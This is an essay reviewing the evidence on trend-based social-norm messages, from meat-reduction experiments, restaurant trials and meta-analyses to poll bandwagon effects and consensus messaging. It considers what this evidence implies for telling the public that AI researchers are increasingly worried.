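Barriers could matter more if the campaigner wants people to act, for example by writing to a legislator. Someone who already worries about AI may stay silent because they think nobody else would support regulation. Sabherwal, Pearson and Sparkman (2021) studied a similar case in climate politics, summarised on *Dynamic Social Norms*, a web page from Sparkman's research group, SISC Lab. People who learned that a growing number of Americans were angry about inaction on climate change perceived more public support for climate policies and supported them more themselves. This result is more relevant to AI than the meat experiments because it concerns opinions rather than personal habits. But the message was about fellow citizens, not experts, and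 the researchers describe it as a message about consensus, so the growth alone may not explain its effect.

### Guesswork, effort and inflated numbers

Participants in these experiments may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A person who reads that Americans have started to eat less meat, writes down reasons for it and then rates their own interest in eating less can easily tell which answer would please the researcher. The mediator measures have the same problem, because "many people will" is the obvious answer when someone has just read about a trend and is asked about its future. The café and toothbrushing experiments largely avoid this problem, but the mediation evidence on why trend messages work comes from the online experiments.

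Readers may also have responded to signs of determination in the wording, and not to the trend. "Have started to make an effort" may suggest a recent, deliberate decision, while "make an effort" could describe an old habit. Aldoh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants understood the two phrases differently. Their pilot survey weakly suggests that the difference is slight. They asked some of the 197 respondents what share of British people make an effort to eat less meat, and others what share have *started* to. Both groups gave average estimates of around 30%.

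The wording that accompanies a trend may also matter. In *Impacts of ecosystem service message framing and dynamic social norms*, adding a trend message to advertisements for tropical forest restoration lowered people's support. The researchers suggest that the accompanying words "Will you join them?" may have made people feel controlled, but they say the same words could have had the opposite effect by hinting at social disapproval. They think context or culture probably matters more than the type of norm.

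Finally, people who hear that a number is growing may conclude that it is already large. Costello, Garvey and colleagues (2023) call this the "uptrend effect", according to the marketing website Kolenda. At an outdoor event, people were more likely to take a free apple when a sign said that the number of Americans eating enough fruit was increasing. The researchers found similar effects across seven studies. On this explanation, a trend message works like an ordinary majority norm, except that the reader only imagines the majority. Someone who reads that "more and more AI experts are worried" could conclude that most of them are. Adding the current figure would correct that impression, but might also weaken the message's effect.

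## What later replications, field trials and meta-analyses found

All of these explanations depend on trend messages having an effect. Researchers have since tested such messages on thousands more people online and on customers of cafés, canteens and burger restaurants. Most of the effects were much smaller than the original ones, and a few went in the opposite direction.

### Repeating the online experiment

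The closest repeat of the first meat experiment is the British one in *Dynamic Norms and Food Choice*. Aldoh, Sparks and Harris kept the 30% figure and the question "Why do you think this is?", but wrote about people in the UK instead of Americans. On the same scale from 1 to 7, interest in eating less meat averaged 3.64 among the 276 people given the trend message, 3.68 among the 284 given the static message and 3.41 among the 286 given no message. The trend message did no better than the static one on attitudes, intentions or expectations either.

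The sample was large enough to rule out an effect of the original size. Plausible values for the gap between the two messages run from 0.34 points in favour of the static message to 0.27 points in favour of the trend message, whereas the smallest gap in the American experiments was 0.60. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Their data were about five and a half times as likely if the trend wording made no difference as if it had an effect as large as the original. If they had expected an effect half that size, the same data would have been inconclusive. The trend message could therefore still have a small advantage, up to a d of about 0.15.

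The first experiments left open whether a static minority figure puts people off. Here the static group was slightly more interested in eating less meat than the group that read nothing (d = 0.15, p = .08), the opposite of what the backfire theory predicts. Both message groups scored a little above this control group, perhaps because they had just written down reasons why people eat less meat.

One objection to this replication is that most British people already knew that meat eating was falling, so the static group may have had the trend in mind too. In their 2024 experiment, Aldoh and colleagues addressed this by telling the static group that the figure had barely changed. Both groups read that 33% of British people had successfully taken steps to eat less meat in 2020. The trend group was told this was "a figure increasing every year over the previous 5 years", and the static group was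 told it was "roughly the same figure as in the previous 5 years". Half of each group also saw a line graph, which rose from about 20% to 33% for the trend group and was flat for the static group. A further group read nothing. The 1,294 participants then rated, from 0 to 100, their interest in eating less meat and their intention to do so in the coming week.

| What participants saw | Interest | Intention |
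|---|---|---|
| Trend, text and graph | 49.4 | 51.4 |
| Trend, text only | 42.5 | 43.6 |
| Static, text and graph | 47.2 | 47.9 |
| Static, text only | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Nothing | 46.8 | 47.8 |

With the text and graph versions combined, the trend message again did no better than the static one. Neither static message did worse than no message, so two British experiments have now failed to find the harm that citing a minority figure is supposed to cause.

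The text-only trend message unexpectedly scored 5 points below the text-only static message on interest and 8 points below it on intention. The version with a graph had no such deficit. Perhaps readers doubted a vague phrase about yearly increases, while the graph showed them the exact starting and current figures. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the text-only trend group was still the least interested a week later. A short paragraph seldom has an effect that lasts a week, so chance may have put less interested people in that group. The 2021 replication's trend message, also text only, did about as well as the static one.

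About five in six participants reported a week later what they had eaten. The trend message had not reduced their meat eating any more than the static message had. On average, participants reported eating 1.3 fewer servings of meat than in the week before the experiment, but those who had read no message reported nearly as large a drop. Without a control group, researchers might have attributed the drop to the message.

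Some longer studies had more promising results, but their messages did more than state a trend. In a 2021 study, Sparkman and other colleagues had Americans read opinion pieces that described both the growing number of people eating less meat and the benefits for health, the climate and animals. Regression to the Meat reports that people whose piece encouraged them to cut back said they ate 7% to 9% less meat for at least five months. A piece about giving up meat altogether had a smaller effect that was not significant. Aldoh and colleagues add that neither piece worked overall in a second study with a nationally representative US sample. The piece about cutting back worked there only among participants who resembled the first sample, which was younger, more liberal and more educated than the country as a whole.

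Results outside food are also mixed. *Dynamic Norms and Food Choice* cites an experiment in which high school girls showed more interest in science and engineering degrees after reading that more female graduates were choosing them than girls who read a static norm. It also cites a randomised trial in Sweden in which feedback on household waste worked no better with a dynamic norm than with a static one.

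### Trials with real customers

*Dynamic norms drive sustainable consumption* (2019) reported the clearest success outside the laboratory. Loschelder and colleagues tracked 23,946 hot drinks sold over fourteen weeks. A sign told café customers that more and more people were switching from disposable cups to a sustainable alternative, and invited them to join in by choosing a reusable mug. The share of drinks sold in reusable mugs rose by 4.1 percentage points, from roughly 24% to 28%. Loschelder and colleagues had preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

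According to Coglode's *Dynamic Norms*, a short summary for marketers and designers, customers saw the sign only in the last four weeks of the study. The study therefore compares later weeks with earlier ones, so its estimate of the sign's effect would include the effects of anything else that changed, such as the weather or the mix of customers. The sign also asked people to help protect the environment, which is a reason to use a mug regardless of what other customers do. A follow-up online experiment in the same paper avoids the timing problem. In it, the trend message beat a static norm, an injunctive norm, a combination of the two, and no norm.

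Messages encouraging reusable cups don't always work so well. *Testing Social Norms and Financial Incentives to Increase Reusable Cups Consumption* (Meir and Hochman, 2026) compared successive weeks at a busy café in Tel Aviv, where only 3.33% of hot drinks were initially sold in reusable cups. The share was 3.59% in a week with a norm message that appealed to customers' local identity and 4.19% in a week with a small discount. Chance could explain both increases. The message wasn't specifically about a trend, but the discount is a useful comparison because it shows how little any cheap measure may achieve when few customers carry a cup.

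In *Developing a Scalable Dynamic Norm Menu-Based Intervention to Reduce Meat Consumption*, Sparkman, Weitz and colleagues (2020) tried to adapt the original café experiment on meat eating for restaurants. Instead of handing out surveys, they added a short note to menus, such as "We've noticed customers are starting to choose more meatless dishes", and compared orders on days with and without it. They assumed that a note would have less effect than a survey, but still expected vegetarian orders to rise by 4 to 5 points.

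The actual gains were 1 to 2.5 points at a campus burger café, on a website that delivered lunches to businesses, and at lunchtime in an expensive Italian restaurant. Whether these gains were statistically significant depended on which customers the researchers included and which statistical model they used. At dinner in the Italian restaurant, the note significantly reduced vegetarian orders, by 3.7 points according to Regression to the Meat. The delivery website closed ten days into its trial, so the researchers collected much less data there than planned.

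Two British trials randomly assigned whole restaurants, which none of these studies had done. *A dynamic social norm messaging intervention to reduce meat consumption* (Çoker, Pechey and colleagues, 2022) tested a message in 22 restaurants inside a retail chain's shops. Each restaurant's screens showed the message for two weeks and left it out for another two. It said that more and more of the chain's customers were choosing its vegetarian options. Plant-based dishes made up about 10% of main meals with or without the message, and the results rule out a change of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

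That message was easy to miss, though. It appeared in a small circle in the corner of screens that rotated through pictures of meals, and the chain reserved the most prominent menu screen for its most profitable food. When the researchers checked nine of the restaurants, only one was displaying the message roughly as planned.

The next trial, reported in *Testing the effect of a dynamic descriptive social norm message* (Çoker, Pechey and Jebb, 2025), used much larger displays of the message. Twelve workplace cafeterias displayed it on banners, posters and floor stickers for eight weeks, while 13 others displayed nothing. The wording included the name of the customers' employer ("More and more of your [company name] colleagues are choosing veggie options") and an invitation to "join them today".

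The meat-free share of meals sold went from 27.7% to 27.3% in the cafeterias with the message and stayed at 24.9% in the others. After adjusting for whether a cafeteria had started above or below average, the estimated effect was -2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from -7.3 to 2.9, so the data are also compatible with a modest gain. The estimate is a difference between the two groups of cafeterias, although Regression to the Meat reports it as a 2.2-point fall in vegetarian sales.

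Regression to the Meat also describes a trial by Biggs and colleagues (2025) in seven British university cafeterias. Four cafeterias had signs about a trend in a group socially close to the diners, and three had signs about a more distant group. The odds that diners would buy a vegetarian meal fell with both kinds of sign. But the researchers didn't assign the signs at random, so something else may have changed in those cafeterias. Çoker and colleagues list further trials that found no effect, including one in a Dutch online supermarket.

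A recent trial by Edwards and colleagues (2026) at a German burger chain had more favourable results. For two weeks, customers who ordered at self-service screens saw a trend message, a static message, a neutral message or no message. According to Faunalytics' *Marketing Plant-Based Meals Using Dynamic Social Norms*, the trend message raised sales of plant-based meals by about 8%, with a fairly wide margin of error, and the static message had no clear effect. Regression to the Meat puts the gain from the trend message at about 1 percentage point. The two figures are consistent if plant-based meals made up around 12% of sales.

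More importantly, the two accounts disagree about how restaurants were assigned to messages. Faunalytics says the assignment was random, while Regression to the Meat says the company chose the restaurants by geographic cluster. If it did, that could explain why plant-based sales rose after the messages came down in the restaurants that had shown either norm message, even though the static message had no effect while it was up. Plant-based sales were growing across the whole chain, and they may have been growing faster in the regions the company picked. Faunalytics instead suggests that the messages had a delayed effect on regular customers.

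Edwards and colleagues also ran an online experiment that doesn't have this problem. They randomly assigned 892 people from eight countries to see one of four messages on a fast-food menu. The trend message made people almost 20% more likely to choose a plant-based meal than a message unrelated to norms did. An injunctive message also increased plant-based choices, but the static one again did not. However, the participants were only pretending to order, so they didn't have to pay for a plant-based meal or eat it instead of a burger.

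### What the studies show when pooled

No single trial can precisely measure an effect of one or two percentage points, so pooled results matter here. In web experiments by Weikertová and colleagues (2024), trend messages convinced people that meatless diets were spreading but did not make them prefer such a diet. Their paper also includes a meta-analysis of how trend messages affect preferences for vegetarian meals. Regression to the Meat reports that the meta-analysis estimated the effect at d = 0.07, with a 90% chance that the true value lies between 0.01 and 0.12. If half of an audience would have preferred the vegetarian meal anyway, an effect of 0.07 would raise that share to about 53%.

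Other ways of persuading people to eat less meat do little better. A meta-analysis by the newsletter's author and colleagues included many efforts that had nothing to do with norms, and the average effect was also d = 0.07. Trend messages may therefore look weak partly because meat eating is hard to change.

The broadest evidence is the meta-analysis by Reintgen Kamphuisen and colleagues, which covers 79 studies from 49 articles on many kinds of environmental behaviour. It found an overall effect of r = .03 to .10, which the researchers call "very small". The estimate by Weikertová and colleagues corresponds to an r of about .035, near the bottom of that range.

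An effect of this size would raise a 10% share of plant-based meals to between 11% and 14%, and a 25% share to between 27% and 32%. The gains of 1 to 2.5 points from menu notes roughly match the lower part of this range. The two British restaurant trials rule out the top of the range but are consistent with the lower part, because neither could reliably distinguish a gain of 1 or 2 points from no gain.

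The pooled figure warrants caution for two reasons. First, studies that find an effect are easier to publish, so an average of published studies tends to be too high, and even a modest bias could account for much of an effect this small. Second, the headline range doesn't show whether the comparison groups had read a static norm or no norm, so it can't separate the benefit of the trend wording from the benefit of mentioning a norm at all.

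Reintgen Kamphuisen and colleagues also asked which kinds of trend message work better. The table below gives their results, with an example of how each might apply to a message about AI researchers.

| Element of the message | Larger effects | Smaller effects | Example of the more effective kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | General | Specific | "Experts" instead of "authors at six AI conferences" |
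| Direction of change | Away from the unwanted behaviour | Towards the desired one | "Fewer researchers dismiss the risk" instead of "more researchers worry" |
| Subject of change | People, or people and behaviour together | Behaviour alone | "Researchers have started to worry" instead of "worry is spreading" |
| Timeframe | Shorter | Longer | "In the past year" instead of "in the past ten years" |
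| Type of norm | Descriptive and injunctive | Descriptive only | Adding that more researchers think their colleagues *should* worry |

These comparisons are between studies and were not randomized. Studies whose messages described a short timeframe may also have differed in behaviour, country or outcome, and any of those differences could have produced the larger effect. All 79 studies were about the environment, so the examples in the last column are guesses about how the pattern would carry over to messages about AI.

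Some results also conflict with common advice. Sparkman and others recommend naming a group the audience identifies with, yet messages about general groups did better than messages about specific ones. In the university cafeterias, the signs about a close group didn't help either. The timeframe result is hard to apply accurately, because it is difficult to get the three data points Cialdini's rule requires within a single year.

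Two studies suggest that the current level still matters when a message mentions a trend. Aldoh and colleagues report that Dutch participants responded more strongly to a message about 80% of the population eating less meat than to one about 20% doing so. Malta and colleagues (2024) compared a static message, a trend message and a combination of the two. The combination was best at convincing people that plant-based food is important, according to Granato and Mugge's *Leveraging social norms for sustainable behaviour* (2025). This is one of the few results about what people believe rather than what they eat or plan to eat.

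### Whether better messages would do better

The newsletter Regression to the Meat reports that most of the meat studies found no effect, a few found small gains and a few found losses. It says this pattern is what one would expect if "the true effect is a null and the outcome is noisy". *Comparing the impact and mechanistic pathways of micro-environmental interventions*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports similarly mixed results from five trials of trend messages. Two raised vegetarian sales, two had no effect and one lowered them.

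However, this kind of tally can't distinguish a small effect from no effect. If a message raised sales by one point, most trials of the usual size would detect no effect, and a few would find a loss by chance. Both meta-analyses put the average effect slightly above zero, so a small positive average effect seems more likely than none, although publication bias could account for much of that average.

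People who are more hopeful about trend messages reply that most trials haven't tested them properly. Their best argument is that customers didn't read the messages. In the original café experiment, diners saw the message in a survey they had to fill in. They can ignore a note on a menu, and Simmons (2020), who interviewed Sparkman and Malhotra for Stanford's business school, reports that most diners in the menu studies never read it. A banner across the whole menu worked no better than a small note. The best design looked like a sticky note in the top left corner, as if someone had made a special effort to tell the customer something.

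In the last two weeks of their trial in workplace cafeterias, Çoker and colleagues interviewed 155 customers, and 57% didn't remember seeing any of the banners, posters or stickers. Of the 67 who did, only three could say what the trend message was. More of them remembered the stars that marked vegetarian dishes on the menu. Only three said the materials had encouraged them to change their lunch.

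In the original café, the trend message raised meatless orders by 13 or 14 points compared with the control group. If it had worked equally well on the 43% of cafeteria customers who noticed the materials, a rough calculation suggests that meat-free sales would have risen by about 6 points, a larger rise than the trial's results are consistent with. If it had worked that well only on the 2% who could repeat the message, sales would have risen by about 0.3 points, which is too little for a trial of 25 cafeterias to detect. So the message may still work on people who take it in, but a poster seems to be a poor way to reach them.

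But inattention can't explain the results of the online experiments. Participants in the 2021 replication had to write an answer about the message, and in the 2024 study Aldoh and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than five seconds on the text. The trend wording had no overall advantage in either study. These studies are probably a better guide to messages about AI researchers, because people are likely to come across those in an article or a talk rather than on their way to get food.

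Another reply is that people who read the message may not have believed it. Of 50 cafeteria customers who had seen the materials, 31 said they found the message believable. Some doubt would have been reasonable, because the share of meat-free meals in the cafeterias without the message was flat over the 16 weeks of the study, so customers there could not have seen much of a trend for themselves. But disbelief doesn't explain the experiments by Weikertová and colleagues either, since their participants did come to see meatless diets as more of a trend but still didn't want to adopt one.

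Some people may also have thought the messages weren't meant for them. Simmons reports that a third of the participants in related studies thought the message was for vegetarians, which gave non-vegetarians a reason to ignore it. At the campus burger café, it was mainly customers with a Stanford ID who changed their orders, perhaps because tourists didn't think of themselves as the customers in the note. Faunalytics' *Using “Dynamic Norms” On Menus To Make Change* reports a 1.4% increase in vegetarian orders among diners who had eaten there before.

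The effect of a norm message may also depend on people's personal norms, meaning their sense of what they themselves ought to do. In *Listen to others or yourself?* (de Groot, Bondy and Schuitema, 2021), both static and dynamic messages about diet worked better on people with weaker personal norms. People with strong personal norms were more likely to cut down on meat whatever they thought others were doing. An average over the whole audience would then hide a larger effect on people with weaker norms. However, the studies that tested messages were quasi-experiments, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results.

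The cafeteria trial weakly suggests the same pattern. The message seemed to do about 10 points worse in cafeterias that already sold a lot of meat-free meals, but the result missed the stricter threshold that Çoker and colleagues had set for such comparisons. The study of opinion pieces suggests the opposite. Its message worked best on young, liberal and educated Americans, who are presumably more likely than most to feel that they should eat less meat.

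Simmons gives two explanations for the reversal at the Italian restaurant. One is that dinner guests there may have been richer than lunch guests, and earlier research suggests that wealthy people dislike following the crowd. The other is that people who go out for a special dinner may not be in the mood to think about their diet. Sparkman imagined them thinking, "You can't tell me what to do". The menu note had not told anyone what to do. In later tests, versions that did, along the lines of "people are changing, and you should too", had much less positive results.

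In two laboratory experiments on fast fashion, Granato and Mugge found that participants who learned that wasteful shopping was both common and increasing bought fewer clothes than participants who read other combinations of norms. They attribute this to "social moral cleansing", in which people who see others behave badly try to make up for it by behaving better. People may therefore follow a trend they approve of or don't mind, but resist one they think is wrong.

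Each of these explanations is plausible, but researchers proposed most of them after seeing the results. If lunch guests had ignored the note and dinner guests had followed it, someone could have argued that people are more open to new things on a special evening. With enough differences between customers, meals and restaurants to choose from, researchers can nearly always find a group for whom the message worked. They could test an explanation better by naming that group in advance and then trying the message on it again. The second opinion-piece study is a reason for caution, because the effect disappeared in the country as a whole and came back only in the subgroup that matched the first sample.

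Malhotra told Simmons that the size of an effect needs to be weighed against its cost, and that a note on a menu costs almost nothing: "If it's really, really cheap and easy to do, then why not do it?" This defence of trend messages doesn't depend on finding the right group, and it is a good argument as long as the average effect is positive. At the Italian restaurant, the note cost as little at dinner as at lunch, and the researchers discovered that it was backfiring only because they counted the orders.

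## From the habits of peers to the beliefs of experts

Nearly all the trials so far tested whether people would copy something that other customers, students or citizens were doing. A campaigner who uses a message about worried AI researchers is instead trying to change what readers believe. The message also describes specialists whom most readers have never met, rather than people like themselves.

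Describing beliefs instead of habits probably makes the message weaker. Someone can order a vegetarian lunch to fit in, but they can't decide to believe in a risk for the same reason, though they can say that they do. Describing experts instead of peers could make the message stronger, because AI researchers presumably know a good deal about AI that the public doesn't, whereas other diners know little about lunch that a customer doesn't.

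### Trends in public opinion

Political scientists were testing trend messages about opinions decades before anyone wrote about dynamic norms. They were looking for a bandwagon effect, in which some people adopt an opinion because they learn that the majority holds it. The opposite is an underdog effect, in which learning the majority's opinion moves people towards the minority's.

Catherine Marsh's *Back on the Bandwagon* (1985) compared static and dynamic messages about whether abortion should be easier or harder to get in Britain. Some people heard the static claim, "In fact most people want abortion to be made easier/harder to get." Others heard that "the trend in recent polls" was towards making it easier, or harder, to get. Since each claim was given in both versions, some participants must have heard something false, but in a pilot with 71 people, interviewers recorded only one challenge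 to the information.

Marsh came to think that figures for changes in opinion are "possibly the most influential" poll results, and pointed out that they are also the least reliable. A poll of 1,000 people that puts support at 40% has a margin of error of about 3 points. The change between two such polls has a margin of more than 4 points, because both polls have sampling error. Newspapers still prefer to report changes.

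Marsh and John O'Brien, a market researcher, followed this up in 1989 with a telephone survey about the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union. *1989 landmark paper warns of fresh dangers in reporting of opinion polls*, published by Britain's Market Research Society, describes how interviewers asked people which way they thought opinion was moving, then told them that recent polls showed it moving either towards staying in or towards getting out. The message had a "marked effect" on how people said they would vote in a referendum. However, if both messages work equally well, the gap between two groups who hear opposite trends is about twice the effect of either message alone.

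The effect also varied between people. Marsh and O'Brien found that trends most influenced people who knew little about the subject and those who were neutral about membership, and least influenced people without strong feelings. The last result is odd, since one might expect people who don't care much to be the easiest to sway. Perhaps they also don't care what others think.

The largest experiment on trends in opinion is about elections. Van Der Meer, Hakhverdian and Aaldering (2016), in *Off the Fence, onto the Bandwagon?*, showed 23,421 Dutch voters real poll results from the previous weeks. The results alone did not change how people intended to vote, but emphasising that a party had grown in the polls increased its support. The researchers call the effect "subtle but relevant". The effect was no clearer among undecided voters, which fits poorly with the earlier finding that neutral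 people were easily influenced. *How do opinion polls affect voters?*, a study in Denmark by Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues, also found a bandwagon effect, strongest for parties gaining support.

These election results are encouraging for trend messages, because they come from large samples and the Dutch study used real polls. But a voter may switch to a growing party without coming to agree with it, to avoid wasting a vote on a party that has no chance. Nobody has a comparable reason to switch to a growing opinion about AI.

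The political scientist Matthew Barnfield studied an earlier step, whether people expect a trend to continue. *Momentum in the polls raises electoral expectations* (Barnfield, 2023) reports six experiments with more than 14,000 people in Britain. In the first three, all participants read about an imaginary election in which Party A had 44% and Party B had 40%, then rated Party B's chance of winning from 0 to 10. Some also read that Party B had gained 3, 6 or 9 points in the past month, and they rated its chance 0.50, 0.67 and 0.84 points higher, respectively, than the other participants did.

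In another experiment, people saw two polls in a row. Those who saw Party B rise from 37% to 40% rated its chances at about 4.8, while those who saw it at 40% both times rated them at about 4.4. If only current support mattered, the ratings should have been the other way round, because two polls at 40% are better evidence of 40% support than one at 37% and one at 40%. People evidently saw the rise as a sign of more to come. Current standings still mattered much more. In a later experiment that varied both the standings and the trend, being in first place instead of third raised a party's rating by about 5 points, while a 6-point gain in the polls raised it by about 0.8.

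Barnfield's results strongly support the first half of preconformity, that people expect a trend to continue. They don't show whether people then join the trend, because participants rated a party's chances and not its merits. Barnfield describes the evidence for the bandwagon effect as limited, and adds that people tend to think others are susceptible to it but they are not.

Relatively few studies have tested how polls affect opinions outside elections, and their results conflict. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes the evidence on the bandwagon effects of polls in general as "surprisingly limited". In a summary for the political science website Good Authority, the researchers suggest several reasons why people might join a growing majority. They may want to be liked, want to make peace with a policy that is coming anyway, or think that the crowd knows something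 they don't. The last reason is the most promising for a message about AI researchers.

### What a scientific consensus does to public beliefs

There is much more research on static messages about experts, most of it on climate change. A typical message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* pools 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Reading such a message once raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations (measured as g, which is almost the same as d), but raised their own belief in what the scientists say by only 0.12. If half of an audience would have believed the claim without the message, an effect of 0.12 would raise that to about 55%.

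The message therefore changes people's beliefs about what scientists think much more than it changes people's own views. Similarly, Weikertová's trend messages convinced people that meatless diets were spreading but didn't make the diets more appealing.

Worry may be harder to change than belief. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found small effects on both among more than 10,000 people. The effect on worry was only about 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval that just includes zero. Adding that scientists agree climate change is a crisis made people more confident that scientists think so, but otherwise did no better than the ordinary message about the cause of climate change. This is a poor sign for messages about AI, because "researchers are worried" is closer to the claim about a crisis than to the claim about a cause.

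Researchers disagree about whether consensus messages increase support for public action. The 27-country test found no direct effect, whereas *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), which combined nine studies with 12,975 participants, found an increase. The two results may be compatible, because the meta-analysis estimated a chain of effects, from perceived consensus to belief and worry and then to support, and a chain of small effects can exist without a detectable change in support. The later links in the chain also rest on correlations, so the meta-analysis has the same weakness as the mediation analyses discussed earlier.

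The effects also depend on the audience. Tschötschel, in *What is the Impact of Consensus Messages in Germany?*, notes that seven of those nine studies were done in the United States and that the effects in Germany are almost negligible. One likely reason is that most Germans already accept that humans are changing the climate. With vaccines, consensus messages seem to change only what people think scientists believe. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that such messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 10 percentage points, but it found no causal evidence that this increased support for vaccination.

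All of these messages describe near-unanimity, but AI researchers are far from unanimous about catastrophe. A low figure can reduce perceived agreement. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, people initially estimated that about 79% of scientists agreed about climate change. A message about high agreement raised the average estimate to 92%, and one about relatively low agreement lowered it to 67%. A true figure of 38% for AI researchers could likewise reassure a reader who had assumed that most were worried.

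Adding a trend might soften the reassuring effect, but this is a guess. This literature seems to have no experiments that describe expert agreement as growing, perhaps because agreement about climate change has little room left to grow.

### When one person explains a change of mind

The nearest substitute is research on individual converts. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 727 American adults. It used three video excerpts from a talk by Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who once opposed genetically modified crops and now supports them.

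| Video | Length | What Lynas did |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 1:30 | Gave arguments for the crops |
| Conversion | 1:23 | Gave his old objections, called them myths and gave the arguments for the crops |
| Explained conversion | 3:15 | Did the same, and described how reading the scientific literature changed his mind |

Lyons and colleagues had two theories about why a convert might persuade people. Admitting a mistake in public is embarrassing and may lose a speaker friends, so listeners might trust a convert more. Or the conversion might make the arguments themselves seem stronger. The results supported the second theory. Both conversion videos raised the perceived strength of the arguments by about 0.28 points on a 7-point scale, and people who found the arguments stronger tended to have more favourable attitudes to the crops. The videos barely changed attitudes through trust in the speaker.

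The overall effect was small. The published coefficients add up to a difference of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations between the conversion videos and the advocacy video, which is hard to distinguish from chance with about 240 people per group. The comparison was also blurred because 54% of those who watched the advocacy video thought Lynas had changed his mind in that one too. Only the conversion videos rebutted objections, which may have made the arguments look stronger no matter who delivered them.

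If Lyons and colleagues are right, a trend message alone may be less persuasive, because Lynas gave viewers his reasons, while "more and more AI researchers are worried" contains no argument that could look stronger. A campaigner might do better to quote a researcher who used to dismiss the risk and can explain what changed, although one researcher's change of mind is much weaker evidence about the field than a survey.

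### Why experts' opinions are evidence

A reader can follow experts for social reasons, such as wanting to sound well informed, but also because experts' views can be evidence. A researcher's worry is evidence of danger if researchers are more likely to worry when the danger is real. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious risk, and that 60% of researchers would worry if it did and 30% if it didn't. Learning that one randomly chosen researcher is worried should double the reader's odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 18%.

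Those two percentages matter more than the number of worried people. If researchers would worry equally often in either case, perhaps because they enjoy science fiction, their worry is not evidence, though a reader who is merely conforming would still respond to it.

People seem to learn about experts while learning from them. *Learning from and about scientists*, a survey experiment with 2,545 people, found that a consensus message also affects how credible climate scientists seem, especially how skilled. These changes in perceived credibility accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief, though that estimate too comes from a mediation analysis. The same process could work against a message about AI. A reader who finds the idea of AI catastrophe absurd may hear that more researchers believe in it and conclude that the researchers aren't very sensible.

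### Whether the trend adds anything to the current figure

Readers who trust experts may find it natural to go further and adopt the view that experts appear to be moving towards. Whether this makes sense depends on how experts change their minds.

A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% but expects, on average, to put it at 15% next year is being inconsistent. If they expect next year's evidence to justify 15% on average, then 15% is already their best estimate. In probability theory, a rational person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

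It doesn't follow that the *direction* of the next change is unpredictable. Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk for the funder Open Philanthropy, explains the difference in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then still in the future, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should therefore be

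0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

This person will probably become more worried, since there is an 80% chance of a rise from 42% to 50%. But there is also a 20% chance of a fall to 10%. Weighted by probability, the 8-point rise and the 32-point fall cancel out exactly.

The example reveals a problem with any message about the *share* of experts who are worried. Suppose that 1,000 researchers all reason in this way, and that a survey counts someone as worried if they put the risk at 45% or more. None of them counts as worried today, but there is an 80% chance that all of them soon will, even though their average expected probability hasn't changed. A forecast that more experts will be worried is therefore no reason, by itself, to raise one's own estimate, whereas a forecast that their average probability will rise could be.

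A listener might always adopt the average expert's probability, currently 10%. Suppose a forecaster the listener trusts expects that average to be 15% in five years, after allowing for the chance that it falls. The listener should then move to 15% now, because waiting for the experts to get there would mean ignoring the forecast.

The experts can read the forecast too, and if they were rational and believed it, they would already have changed their views. The forecast can only be right if the experts are slow to respond to what they know, or if the forecaster knows something they don't. Otherwise, a past rise adds no information beyond the current figure, and experts who have climbed from 5% to 10% give a listener the same reason for concern as experts who were at 10% all along. Barnfield's participants reasoned differently about parties, but rising support can itself help a party, whereas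 rising belief in a claim doesn't make it true.

Real people are often slow to update their beliefs. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* argues that beliefs commonly drift in predictable directions, for example as people sort themselves into political camps. Carlsmith gives a personal example. In a report on AI risk, Carlsmith had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that someone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%, which implies only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. Carlsmith soon realised that this was too low, because anyone facing such machines would be much more frightened. If many researchers have yet to make the same correction, a rise in their worry so far is some reason to expect a further rise. But one person's account can't show how common the delay is.

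Carlsmith also derives a limit on how far a rational person can expect their worry to grow. The chance they give to their estimate of a risk multiplying by some number can't be more than one divided by that number. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can't also think it more than 10% likely that they will one day put it at 10%, since that possibility alone would bring their average future estimate above 1%.

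The limit is a problem for people who say they will start worrying once the experts do. Suppose someone would put the risk at 5% if most AI researchers became worried, and thinks there is a 40% chance they will. That person should already put the risk at 2% or more (0.4 × 5%).

### Why later converts may count for less

A trend can also mislead by making one piece of evidence look like many. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be serious or not serious. Ten researchers each have private evidence, such as an experiment, that points to the right answer two times out of three. They announce their views one at a time, and each has heard all the earlier ones. If someone's information is exactly balanced, they go with their own evidence.

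If the first researcher's evidence suggests that the risk is serious, they say they are worried, and the odds become 2 to 1. If the second is also worried, the odds become 4 to 1. If the third has evidence *against* the risk, that halves the odds to 2 to 1, which still favours worry, so the third researcher also says they are worried.

| Researcher | Private evidence | Announcement | Odds for an outsider who knows the order |
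|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious | Worried | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | Serious | Worried | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | Not serious | Worried | 4 to 1 |
| 4 to 10 | Either | Worried | 4 to 1 |

From the third researcher onwards, everyone will announce that they are worried regardless of their own evidence, so an outsider learns nothing from their announcements. Economists call this an information cascade. Each researcher is behaving sensibly, but ten worried researchers justify a probability of only 80%. If all ten had reached the same view independently, the probability would be 99.9% (odds of 1,024 to 1). An outsider who sees the number of worried researchers rise from two to ten and treats each one as independent would be far too confident. In this example, one cascade in five ends with everyone agreeing on the wrong answer.

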